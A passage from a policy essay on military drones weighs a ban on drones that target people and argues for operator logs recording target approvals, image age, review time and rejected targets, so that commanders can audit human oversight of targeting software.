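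The military objection has some force, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and a unit facing an assault under jamming may have no other drones that work. But soldiers defending a trench can also use artillery or machine guns. Testing with dummies would catch a drone that openly targets people, but not one whose maker adds that function in a later update. A drone that attacks vehicles could kill the people inside without breaking the ban, depending on how states define an attack on people.

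Logs make the other measures much easier to check, though they don't stop a bad strike. A useful record would include who approved the target, what picture they saw and how old it was, how long they looked at it, and how many drones they were controlling at the time. It should also include rejected targets. If an operator approved all 400 proposed targets in four seconds each, the software may have been very accurate, but a commander would have good reason to test that operator with some wrong proposals.

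Keeping the log at the control station would preserve it if the drone is destroyed and prevent an enemy who captures the drone from getting it. Soldiers may still fear that prosecutors will use a few seconds of video to judge a decision made under fire. An army could partly address this by also recording the conditions the operator faced, such as a failing link or a queue of 15 other requests. That record would also show whether the operator or whoever assigned the drones was at fault.
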